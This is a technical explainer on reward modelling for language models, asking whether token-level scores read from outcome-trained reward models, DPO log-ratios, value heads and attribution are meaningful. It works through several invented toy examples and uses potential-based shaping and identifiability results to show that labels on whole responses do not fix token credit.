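# Do token-level scores from outcome-trained reward models mean anything?

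## What token scores can be read out of a model trained on whole responses?

A large language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. At each position, the model takes the *prefix* (the prompt plus everything written so far) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end-of-sequence token. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems on rewards, a model used this way is called a *policy* because it chooses an action (the next token) in a state (the prefix).

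Feedback on quality usually applies to a whole response. A person reads two finished answers and picks the better one, or a program checks whether a maths solution ends in the right number. Developers train *reward models* to predict these judgements, then use the reward models to train policies. A reward model is *outcome-trained* if all its labels apply to whole responses rather than to single tokens or steps. Researchers still extract *token scores*, numbers attached to single tokens, from such models to try to find where a response went right or wrong. These scores come from four sources: the reward model's outputs at tokens before the last one, the probability ratios of a method called DPO, the predictions of a value head, and attribution.

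### Training on whole responses

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives the usual recipe for an explicit reward model. Its developers took a language model, removed the final layer that produces token probabilities, and trained the model to output a single number instead. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking breaks up into pairs. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

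$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

In the Bradley-Terry model of preference, the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. A gap of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. The InstructGPT team set it by hand so that the labellers' demonstrations had an average reward of zero.

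A transformer computes an internal state at every token, so the layer that produces the reward (the *reward head*) could produce a score at any token in the response. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the standard code uses only the head's score at the last token. The loss therefore doesn't include its scores at earlier tokens.

Where answers are simply right or wrong, developers can drop the pairs. With a label $c$ of 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and a predicted probability of correctness $p$, the cross-entropy loss is

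$$L = -\big[c \log p + (1-c)\log(1-p)\big].$$

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained an early model of this type on grade-school maths. They sampled 100 solutions per problem and labelled each by its final answer alone. Their verifier makes a prediction after every token, and the target for each prediction is the label of the whole solution. (They used squared error by default; cross-entropy made a negligible difference.) So the sound opening steps of a failed solution have the target 0, and every token of a flawed solution that reaches the right answer by luck has the target 1. The token-by-token verifier learned more slowly than one that predicted only at the end, but it eventually performed better and overfitted less. Adding dropout, a standard guard against overfitting, to the end-only verifier closed most of the performance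 gap.

### PPO and DPO

After training the reward model, the next step is to train the policy to earn high rewards without drifting too far from a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The usual objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which measures how far their probabilities differ. A larger $\beta$ penalizes drift more heavily.

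Proximal policy optimization (PPO) works toward this objective by trial and error. The policy generates responses, and the reward model scores them. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than expected and lowers the probability of tokens that led to less. A clipping rule stops PPO from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved a set distance in the favoured direction. To estimate the expected reward, PPO trains a value head alongside the policy.

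Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They start from a known result: for any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the objective above is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too large to compute in practice. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

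$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's, and the Bradley-Terry loss uses only that difference. DPO therefore puts the log-ratios directly into the loss and trains the policy on preference pairs, without sampling or a reward head. The scaled log-ratio is the model's *implicit reward*. *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that this reward can also be learned without pairs, by putting the same log-ratio into a cross-entropy loss and training on solutions marked correct or incorrect.

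### One wrong number, four read-outs

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) uses a convenient test case. The prompt is to list the first 10 numbers of the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The response is 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 13, 21, 34. The only error is the 10, which should be an 8. For simplicity, we treat each number as one token and ignore the commas and the end marker. All the scores below are invented to show the arithmetic, and they make the methods look better than scores from real models often do.

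The most direct read-out applies the reward head at an earlier token. Write $r(x,y_{\le k})$ for its output after token $k$. Nikulkov takes the difference between neighbouring outputs as the contribution of that token:

$$d_k = r(x,y_{\le k}) - r(x,y_{\le k-1}).$$

If the output after "5" is 1.2 and the output after "10" is −0.9, the wrong number, "10", scores the difference, −2.1. These differences add up to the final reward if an empty response counts as zero. Each depends only on the text up to its token, because these networks compute their output at each position from that position and the ones before it.

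DPO's implicit reward splits up even more easily. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum with one term per token:

$$s_k = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the trained model. If the reference model gives "10" a probability of 2% after the prefix ending in "5", training has cut this to 0.5%, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the token scores 0.1 × log(0.25), or about −0.14. A negative score means only that training made this token less likely in this place. DPO's original derivation treats a whole response as one choice, but *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same loss with each token as a separate choice. This is the usual justification for reading the terms one by one. The score for a reasoning step is the sum of the terms for its tokens.

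The value head estimates the *prefix value*, the expected final reward $R$ if the current policy carries on from a given prefix:

$$V(x,y_{\le k}) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid x, y_{\le k}\big].$$

Suppose a correct list earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. The value might be 0.80 after "5" and 0.10 after "10", where the 0.10 is the chance that the policy goes back and corrects itself. PPO uses these values to estimate each token's *advantage*, which is how much choosing that token changed the expected reward compared with the policy's average choice. Ignoring the KL penalty, the one-step estimate is the value after the token minus the value before it, which gives "10" a score of −0.70. The full-return estimate is the final reward, here 0, minus the value before the token, which gives "10" a score of −0.80. But if the value was already 0.80 before the "5", the full-return estimate gives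 that correct number −0.80 as well. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) explains that the full-return estimate is unbiased but noisy, the one-step estimate is less noisy but is biased by the value head's errors, and most PPO code blends the two. A token's reported advantage therefore depends on which estimate or blend was used.

Attribution starts from the other end. It takes the reward for the finished response and divides it among the tokens of the input. A simple version masks one token and records the change:

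$$a_k = r(x,y) - r(x,\,y \text{ with token } k \text{ masked}).$$

If the full response gets a reward of −0.4 and the response with "10" masked gets 0.5, the token's attribution is the difference, −0.9. Other versions use the gradient of the reward with respect to the token's input, or the attention weights inside the network. Shapley values, from game theory, average the effect of adding the token over every subset of the other tokens. The resulting scores sum to the full response's reward minus the reward of a fully masked response.

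| Token | Reward-head difference | DPO log-ratio | Value change (one step) | Attribution by masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.1 | +0.001 | 0.00 | +0.5 |
| 10 (wrong) | −2.1 | −0.139 | −0.70 | −0.9 |
| 13 | +0.3 | +0.010 | 0.00 | −0.2 |
| 21 | +0.1 | +0.002 | −0.05 | +0.2 |
| 34 | +0.1 | +0.001 | −0.05 | +0.2 |

The columns are in different units, so only the pattern within each one matters. The 10 stands out in all four because the numbers were chosen that way. The scores for the 13 differ. It belongs in the sequence, so its reward-head difference could be positive. It doesn't fix the answer, so the value doesn't change. Masking it could raise the reward a little, because 13 looks out of place after 5 and 10. The scores disagree because they measure different things, not because of an arithmetic mistake, and which one should count as the token's quality is a matter of definition.

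### Outcome reward models, process reward models and value functions

These three names cause a lot of confusion, partly because, as Lambert points out, the models can share an architecture and all produce outputs partway through a response. They differ in what the outputs predict and where the training targets come from.

An *outcome reward model* estimates whether a whole response is, or will turn out to be, correct. Its targets are fixed labels collected in advance. A *process reward model* scores each reasoning step, and the standard kind learns from labels on steps. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. These labels locate the first mistake in a wrong solution, while an outcome label shows only that there is one. A *value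 function* (the value head, in PPO) predicts the reward still to come under a particular policy. Its targets come from that policy's own recent attempts, so they shift as the policy improves.

After the 13 in the Fibonacci list, a good outcome reward model and a good value function should both give low scores, because the answer is already wrong. A process reward model might rate the 13 itself as fine, or it might have little basis for rating it, since Lightman and colleagues deliberately stopped supervising at the first incorrect step.

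Papers use these terms more loosely than the definitions above. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, the precursor of the outcome reward model, predicts at every token, while Lightman and colleagues use the prediction at the final token as the score for a solution. Some papers train on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions with the Bradley-Terry loss and call the result an outcome reward model; Lambert classes it as an ordinary preference model. Wang and colleagues use "outcome reward model" for any set-up in which every token before the last earns zero. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) calls its outcome-supervised model a value model because it is meant to judge unfinished solutions by how likely they are to end in a correct answer. Step labels can also come from outcomes, and a common shortcut is to sample several continuations from the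 end of each step and label the step by how many reach the right answer. Lambert still counts a model trained this way as a process reward model, though what it learns looks much like a prefix value.

### What people want token scores for

The main attraction of token scores is a denser training signal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes outcome rewards as easy to obtain at scale where an automatic checker exists, but sparse, since they don't identify which step caused the success or failure. Dividing responsibility for a result among the tokens that led to it is called *credit assignment*, and it gets harder as responses get longer. Step labels would help, but producing them takes a lot of computation even without human labellers. Yuan and colleagues calculate that sampling eight continuations from each step of a ten-step solution adds 80 samples per problem. They put the computation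 for one such pipeline at 38.8 times that of training an outcome reward model. Getting token scores from an existing model would take very little computation by comparison.

Another use is guided decoding, in which the policy generates several continuations and a scorer selects which unfinished responses to keep. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes search methods that prune weak candidates this way. A model whose scores are meaningful only at the last token is no use here, because the selection happens before the response is finished.

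Token scores might also locate errors. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a verifier on final-answer labels, measures how the verifier's confidence changes from one step to the next, and applies a threshold to these changes to find the first error. It then trains a process reward model on the resulting labels, so any fault in the verifier's intermediate scores passes into that model.

Token scores can also be used to audit a reward model. Nikulkov gives the example of a model built for safety, which ought to give negative increments to unsafe content; if the drops fall somewhere else, something has gone wrong in training. Cobbe and colleagues tried an early version of this by colouring each token of a solution according to the verifier's prediction. One solution gives someone's spending as \$64 instead of \$88, and after that mistake the verifier rates the solution as wrong with high confidence. However,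 its confidence in the solution had already been falling before the mistake. Another solution subtracts 400 from the price of the wrong jewel, and the verifier misses the error and rates the answer correct. Cobbe and colleagues show five such solutions, which they describe as cherry-picked.

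## What would make a token score right?

In one of the solutions that Cobbe and colleagues coloured in, the verifier's confidence began to fall before the mistake. If the scores should mark errors, that early fall is a false alarm. If they should predict the final answer, it may have been a good forecast, since the solution did go wrong. There are at least six things that a token score might be meant to measure:

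- Step correctness is whether the token or step is true, or follows from what came before.
- Prefix value is the chance that a stated policy reaches the right answer from here.
- Advantage is how much the token changes that chance.
- Replacement effect is how much the chance of success differs between this token and a particular alternative.
- Human judgement is whether a person would mark this stretch of text as good or bad.
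- Influence on the reward model is how much the model's own output depends on the token.

Researchers disagree about whether a process reward model should predict step correctness or eventual success. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the term covers both kinds of model and chooses correctness. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines the quality of a step as its prefix value. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) uses separate labels for correctness and eventual success.

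### One solution with different right scores

Suppose a policy has to work out 48 × 25 + 17 × 6 − 100. The answer is 1,202, but the solution below ends in 1,212. The prefix values are made up, but within the example each is the exact chance that this policy finishes with 1,202 if it continues from the end of that line. The chance before line 1 is 0.60. For simplicity, each line counts as one token.

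| Line | Text | Correct? | Prefix value after the line | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add up forty-eight 25s: 25, 50, 75 and so on. | Yes | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 2 | Or use 48 × 25 = 12 × 100. | Yes | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 12 × 100 = 1,020. | No | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 4 | Check: 12 hundreds are 1,200, so use 1,200. | Yes | 0.62 | +0.07 |
| 5 | 17 × 6 = 112. | No | 0.05 | −0.57 |
| 6 | 1,200 + 112 = 1,312. | The sum is right, the 112 is wrong | 0.05 | 0.00 |
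| 7 | 1,312 − 100 = 1,212. | The subtraction is right, the 1,312 is wrong | 0.00 | −0.05 |

Line 1 is a valid way to multiply, but it gives the policy dozens of opportunities to miscount, so it halves the chance of success. Line 3 is false but lowers the chance of success by only 0.05, because this policy nearly always corrects the error. The valid line's penalty is therefore six times as large as the false line's, even though these values contain no estimation error. Line 6 adds its two numbers correctly but leaves the chance of success unchanged, because the policy is already very unlikely to reach the right answer. Line 7 subtracts correctly but still has a negative advantage, because finishing the solution removes the last chance to fix it.

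Prefix value and advantage also rank lines 1 and 6 in opposite orders. Line 1 has the higher prefix value (0.30 against 0.05) but the lower advantage. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this affects a search that keeps only the unfinished solutions with the highest prefix values. One step lowers the chance of success by 0.05, and another, from a weaker starting point, raises it by 0.20. The search keeps the first step and drops the second.

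To get a replacement effect, someone has to choose the replacement. If line 5 had 102 in place of 112, the chance of success would be, say, 0.90, so the effect of writing 112 is 0.05 − 0.90 = −0.85. The advantage is smaller, at −0.57, because this policy writes 102 only two times in three and its average choice is already worth just 0.62. Line 6 is stranger. Replace 1,312 with 1,302 and the line becomes a false sum, but 1,302 happens to be the correct running total, so the chance of success jumps to about 0.90. Replace it with 1,322 and the chance stays near 0.05. The same token has an effect of −0.85 or roughly zero, depending on the alternative. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, deals with this by comparing the action taken, $a$, with the average of four sampled alternatives:

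$$p(a) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p(a_k),$$

where $p$ is the chance of success after each action. The result still applies only to those four alternatives.

Human judgement mixes correctness with usefulness. Lightman and colleagues told their labellers to mark a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, and let them mark it neutral if it was technically valid but a poor suggestion. Line 1 could easily get a neutral. People also disagree about plain errors. For the benchmark *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), up to five experts with doctoral-level mathematics looked for the first error in each solution. The team discarded about 30% of solutions because no three experts agreed. In the hardest of the four problem sets, the first three experts agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed solutions that the team kept.

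A token's influence on the reward model's output is a separate matter. Suppose a reward model has learned to give higher scores to text containing the word "Check". Deleting that word from line 4 might change the output more than correcting the 112 would. An attribution that gives "Check" the largest score would then be faithful, meaning it correctly describes what the output depends on, even though that dependence is a flaw in the reward model.

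The right target for a token score depends on what the score is for. Setlur and colleagues argue that step rewards exist to help a policy find right answers, and that a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way. They therefore want rewards to measure progress, and by that standard line 1 deserves its penalty. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that the correctness of a step is a fixed fact, and that labels based on later success add noise to it, because a policy can reach a right answer from a wrong step and a wrong answer from a right one. Someone checking a proof needs a score for correctness, which would be high for line 1 and low for line 3, even though line 3 did almost no damage.

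The gap between the two grows with difficulty. Among solutions with a correct final answer, Zheng and colleagues found an error in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for their hardest set of problems. The solutions came from open models of 2024, so today's rates may differ.

### Prefix value depends on who continues

The value of 0.05 after line 5 is specific to one policy. A stronger policy that rechecks every product might recover 95% of the time from the same text, so the advantage of line 5 would be close to zero for that policy. Setlur and colleagues point out that a very capable policy can't be used to distinguish good steps from bad ones, because it succeeds after both, and neither can a very weak one, because it fails after both. They measure progress with a separate "prover" policy, chosen so that its success varies across the steps that the trained policy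 writes.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two kinds of step labels made from sampled continuations, soft and hard. A soft label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and a hard label marks the step correct if at least one does. According to *SCAN* (2025), a model trained on such labels learns only the likelihood that the model writing the continuations will reach the right answer.

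Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, measured how much the choice of continuing model matters. They produced hard labels for 1,000 solutions with two models, one based on Qwen2.5-7B and one on Llama-3.1-8B. The labels matched on 79% of steps, and less often in longer solutions. Some of that disagreement is probably due to chance. With eight continuations, a step with a true value of 0.05 gets at least one success about a third of the time, so two runs of the same model would often disagree about line 5.

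A reward model normally has no input that identifies the policy, so it gives a prefix one score whoever continues. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, compared one process reward model's scores with the actual success rates of six language models. On a standard set of maths problems, the average gap was 0.10 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.28 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. (Each model continued its own prefixes, so the texts differed too.) Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts. Let $r$ be the score for a prefix, $q^{\pi_1}$ its value under the policy that produced the training labels, and $q^{\pi_2}$ its value under the policy now in use. Then

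$$r - q^{\pi_2} = \big(r - q^{\pi_1}\big) + \big(q^{\pi_1} - q^{\pi_2}\big).$$

Better training can shrink the first bracket but doesn't change the second. If the labels came from the strong policy above and the weak one now generates the text, a perfectly trained model overestimates the value after line 5 by 0.90. Qiao and colleagues found overestimates when they tested a weaker policy on two sets of visual maths problems.

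The mismatch can also appear within a single training run, because the policy changes as it learns. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps retraining its reward model on recent responses.

### Correctness after the first error

Line 6 adds its numbers correctly, but one of them is wrong, so it is unclear whether the line should count as correct. Zheng and colleagues use a similar case, in which a solution gets x = 2 when x should be 3 and then does valid algebra with the 2. They see no clear answer on whether the later steps are correct, so their benchmark labels only the earliest error. Lightman and colleagues also had a practical reason for stopping at the first mistake. Without an easy way to check the final answer, a labeller already has to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct, so recording its location takes little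 extra work.

Other datasets do label the later steps, under rules that conflict:

- *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes automated labelling that marks every step after the first error as incorrect. That would include line 4, which repairs the error.
- Yang and colleagues count a step as correct if it fixes the earlier mistake or starts a new, error-free approach, and as incorrect if it builds on the mistake. Line 4 passes and line 6 fails.
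- *AudioProcessBench* (2026), on reasoning about sound recordings, accepts a later step that merely restates the current position, but rejects one that uses the earlier error to reach a new conclusion.
- *BioPRM* (2026), on laboratory protocols, doesn't treat an unchanged later step as wrong just because an earlier one is.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) labels prefixes rather than steps. A prefix counts as wrong once it contains an error, and so does every longer prefix. This gives line 6 a definite label. But after a repair like line 4, the prefix still counts as wrong unless the definition changes. The paper treats self-correcting solutions separately.

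Even "first error" has more than one meaning. *LeanPRM* (2026) marks the first step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. *LeanPRM* attributes most of its verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench to this difference, but doesn't test this explanation.

In the worked example, the first error is in line 3, but line 4 repairs it. A scorer that flagged line 5 but not line 3 would fail a first-error test, even though line 5 is the reason the answer is wrong.

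### Ranking, magnitudes and finding the first error

A common way to find the first error is to flag the first step whose score falls below a threshold. With the exact prefix values above, a threshold of 0.5 flags line 1, which is correct, and a threshold of 0.1 flags line 5. No threshold flags line 3, where the first error occurs, and the largest drop is also at line 5. So even a perfect value function fails the first-error test on this solution. Conversely, a method that finds every error might give no information about how much each one lowers the chance of a correct final answer.

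Ranking prefixes correctly is easier than getting the magnitudes of their values right. If a scorer outputs the square of every prefix value, 0.60 becomes 0.36 and 0.30 becomes 0.09. The order stays the same, which is enough for a search that picks the best of several candidates. But squaring can change how the differences between values compare. Lines 3 and 7 both have an advantage of −0.05, but after squaring, their differences are about −0.058 and −0.003. So if token scores are differences between a model's outputs, the model can rank prefixes perfectly and still rank tokens badly.

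In Park and colleagues' experiments, a process reward model's scores were useful for ranking attempts but too high to use as probabilities. Choosing the best of 64 attempts by score raised the small Llama model's accuracy from 22.6% to 47.6%. Park and colleagues then used the same model's scores as probabilities to decide how many attempts each problem needed. The scores were so high that the method made about one attempt per problem, and accuracy dropped back to 22.8%.

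Comparing scores across positions can also fail. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) scores the unfinished work of coding agents. Its scores can be used to rank different attempts cut off at the same step, but not to compare early and late points of one attempt.

Zhang and colleagues compared a model trained on labels from continuations with one trained on human labels. The first was slightly better at choosing among eight answers (65.9% against 64.9%) but much worse at finding the first error (an F1 score of 40.1 against 56.5).

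Tests based on continuations are also limited by sampling noise. Telling 0.60 from 0.55 with reasonable confidence takes roughly 800 continuations from each prefix, but a common number is eight. A test with eight would easily detect the damage in line 5 but would usually miss the damage in line 3. The table below uses the number 1,312 from line 6 to show how much the right score depends on the target.

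| Target | Right score for "1,312" | Test that can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Step correctness | Depends on the rule for steps after an error | Expert labels or a proof checker, most clearly up to the first error |
| Prefix value | 0.05 | Continuations from the prefix, sampled from the stated policy |
| Advantage | 0.00 | Continuations from just before and just after the token, from the same policy |
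| Replacement effect | −0.85 against 1,302; about 0 against 1,322 | Swap in the stated alternative and compare continuations |
| Human judgement | Depends on the instructions to labellers | Span labels from several people, with their rate of agreement |
| Influence on the reward model | Depends on the reward model | Remove or change the token and run the reward model again |

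## Do labels on whole responses determine the token scores?

A label on a whole response constrains that response's total score, but many different sets of token scores add up to the same total. Whether training selects one of them depends on which responses are in the data and how the model computes its reward. DPO has the most developed theory and the strongest case that its token scores have a definite meaning.

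### The token-level reading of DPO

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues treat each token as a separate choice. Let $r_k$ be the reward for token $k$, so that the total reward for a response of $n$ tokens is $R = r_1 + \dots + r_n$. If only the finished response is rewarded, every $r_k$ before the last is zero. Let $V^*_k$ be the value of the prefix ending at token $k$ when the best policy under the usual objective continues from there. This value is the expected future reward minus the expected future KL penalties. $V^*_0$ is the value of the prompt alone, and $V^*_n$ is zero because nothing comes after the last token.

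Choosing token $k$ brings $r_k$ now and $V^*_k$ later, so the choice is worth $Q^*_k = r_k + V^*_k$. DPO's formula for the best policy works for a single token as well as for a whole response, with $Q^*_k$ in place of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y_k\mid x,y_{<k}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})\; e^{(Q^*_k - V^*_{k-1})/\beta}.$$

The value $V^*_{k-1}$ has the same role as $Z(x)$ in the original formula: it makes the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives the token score:

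$$s_k = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})} = Q^*_k - V^*_{k-1} = r_k + V^*_k - V^*_{k-1}.$$

This difference is the *optimal advantage*, the worth of the chosen token minus the value of the prefix before it. Now add up the scores for the whole response. Every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

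$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} s_k = R - V^*_0.$$

The leftover term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels as the $Z(x)$ term did, and the loss does not change.

All of this assumes that training has reached the optimum. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) proves a more general version for models that haven't reached it. In that version, each token adds an error term equal to the gap between the model's estimate of that token's worth and the estimate implied by looking one token ahead. Errors with opposite signs can cancel, so a response can have the right total score even when its token scores are wrong.

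### A two-token example

Suppose the vocabulary contains only A and B, and every response has two tokens. The reference model gives each token a probability of 50%, $\beta$ is 1, and the reward is 1 for AA and 0 for the other three responses. The best policy writes AA with probability $e/(e+3)$, or 47.5%, and each of the others with probability 17.5%. It therefore starts with A 65.0% of the time, and after an A it writes another A 73.1% of the time. In AA, the first token's score is ln(0.650/0.5) = 0.263 and the second's is ln(0.731/0.5) = 0.380.

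| Response | Reward | First token's score | Second token's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | +0.263 | +0.380 | +0.643 |
| AB | 0 | +0.263 | −0.620 | −0.357 |
| BA | 0 | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 |
| BB | 0 | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 |

Each total is the reward minus 0.357, the value of the prompt. The pattern makes sense. If the first token is A, the reward is still possible, but a B after it rules the reward out. If the first token is B, later tokens don't affect the reward.

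However, these log-ratio scores aren't ordinary advantages, because $V^*$ includes the KL penalty. If the reference model generates the response, its chance of producing AA rises from 0.25 to 0.50 after the first A and to 1 after the second, so the two advantages are 0.25 and 0.50. Under the best policy, they are 0.256 and 0.269. The log-ratios match neither pair. They also depend on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.05$, each token of AA scores about 0.035.

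If the data cover all four responses, with enough comparisons to establish every preference probability, the DPO loss has a single minimum and the table gives its scores. The comparisons fix the four totals up to a shared constant, and the requirement that the four probabilities add up to 1 fixes the constant. This requires labellers to disagree at the Bradley-Terry rate, preferring AA to BB 73% of the time. If they always prefer AA, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two totals grows, so no finite scores minimise it.

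### Potential-based shaping

So complete data determine DPO's token scores. It doesn't follow that DPO has recovered the rewards that the tokens originally earned.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to every prefix, with zero for finished responses. This function is the *potential*. Then add to each token's reward the potential after the token minus the potential before it:

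$$r'_k = r_k + \Phi_k - \Phi_{k-1}.$$

(The general formula multiplies $\Phi_k$ by a discount factor, which language-model training usually sets to 1.) The added terms telescope, so the total for every response to a prompt shifts by the same amount, $-\Phi_0$, and no policy gains an advantage over another. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, no other change of this kind is certain to preserve the best policy unless one knows more about the environment. The bonus for a single step can still be large and positive, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common misreading that shaping adds nothing at individual steps.

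In the two-token example, set the potential to 1 for the prefix "A" and to 0 everywhere else. The reward moves to a different token:

| Token rewards | First A | A after A | B after A | First B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| DPO log-ratio | 0.263 | 0.380 | −0.620 | −0.357 |

The original rewards assign all of AA's total to the second A, while the shaped rewards assign it all to the first. Both give the same totals, so labellers who follow either produce the same comparisons, and DPO trained on those comparisons learns the token scores in the third row.

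Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any dense reward function, meaning one with a value at every token, up to shaping. They count two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by shaping, and they show that every equivalence class contains a log-ratio. DPO can find the right class but can't identify which reward function in it produced the labels.

In text generation, each class contains every way of dividing the same response totals among tokens, provided each token's score depends only on the text up to that token. If two sets of token rewards give every response the same total, the accumulated difference between them up to token $k$, $\Phi_k$, is a well-defined potential because each prefix can be reached in only one way. This potential is zero at the end of each response because the totals agree, so the two sets differ only by shaping. *Partial Identifiability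 and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the equivalent result for environments in general.

Collecting more labels on whole responses doesn't determine the token scores. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that even unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete sequences determine a reward function only up to shaping, ignoring rewards for events that can't happen. Knowing the exact total reward for every sequence also leaves shaping undetermined. Comparisons of arbitrary fragments remove the ambiguity, but they include comparisons of a single step with no step at all. For text, people would have to judge whether one token in one place is better than no token, and outcome training doesn't collect such labels.

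The requirement that next-token probabilities add up to 1 selects the log-ratio from its class. This requirement comes from how DPO writes its reward, not from the labels. But every member of the class has the same optimal advantage, so the log-ratio of a perfectly trained DPO model still measures how much a token helps the best KL-regularised policy. Like any advantage, this needn't match whether the step is correct.

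*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that labellers might compare either summed rewards or *regret*, meaning how far the choices fell short of the best ones. The same loss can be used under either assumption, but the fitted numbers are rewards under the first and optimal advantages under the second. For two complete responses to one prompt, the summed reward and the summed advantage differ by the same constant, so the labels can't show which assumption is true.

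### What a limited set of comparisons leaves open

Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses. Suppose the data for the two-token example contain only one comparison, AA against BB, and nine labellers in ten prefer AA. The loss is lowest when the gap between the two total scores is ln 9, or about 2.2. With the uniform reference, that means the model has to make AA nine times as likely as BB. There are many ways to do this, and here are three:

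| Model | Chance of A: first / after A / after B | Scores in AA | Scores in BB |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the first token | 90% / 50% / 50% | 0.588, 0 | −1.609, 0 |
| All on the second token | 50% / 90% / 90% | 0, 0.588 | 0, −1.609 |
| Split evenly | 75% / 75% / 75% | 0.405, 0.405 | −0.693, −0.693 |

All three models have the same loss. A reader who colours the tokens of AA by score would conclude from one model that the first token made the response good, and from another that the second did.

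The models differ on responses outside the data. The first scores AB above BA, the second scores BA above AB, and the third scores them equally, so comparing AB with BA would distinguish the models. Labels on whole responses can carry information about single tokens, but only if the data contain responses that vary the right tokens separately. With a realistic vocabulary and hundreds of tokens, no dataset comes close to covering the combinations. If both responses in a pair start with the same words, the scores for those words are identical and cancel, so the pair gives no direct information about them.

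Since the loss doesn't distinguish between the three models, which one training produces depends on the network's *inductive bias*, its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others because of its architecture, starting point and training algorithm. This bias is easy to work out for two toy networks that start at the reference model. The first is a lookup table with separate adjustable numbers for every prefix. Its first small gradient step puts two-thirds of the change in the gap on the first token, because raising the probability of A there automatically lowers that of B, and both changes widen the gap. The probabilities after A and after B have to be changed separately. The second network ignores the prefix, so it must use the same probabilities everywhere, and the even split is the only solution. A transformer is far more complicated than either, and nobody can work out its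 split in advance from the loss.

Gao and colleagues describe the token scores of implicit reward models as weakly identified for the same reason, and they warn that the scores may reflect formatting or other features that happen to correlate with success. To address this, they train the score of every prefix against the final outcome. Skalse and colleagues' theorems don't cover this situation because they assume unlimited data and labellers who follow the assumed noise model. Both assumptions are optimistic, so the ambiguity should be larger in practice than the theorems imply.

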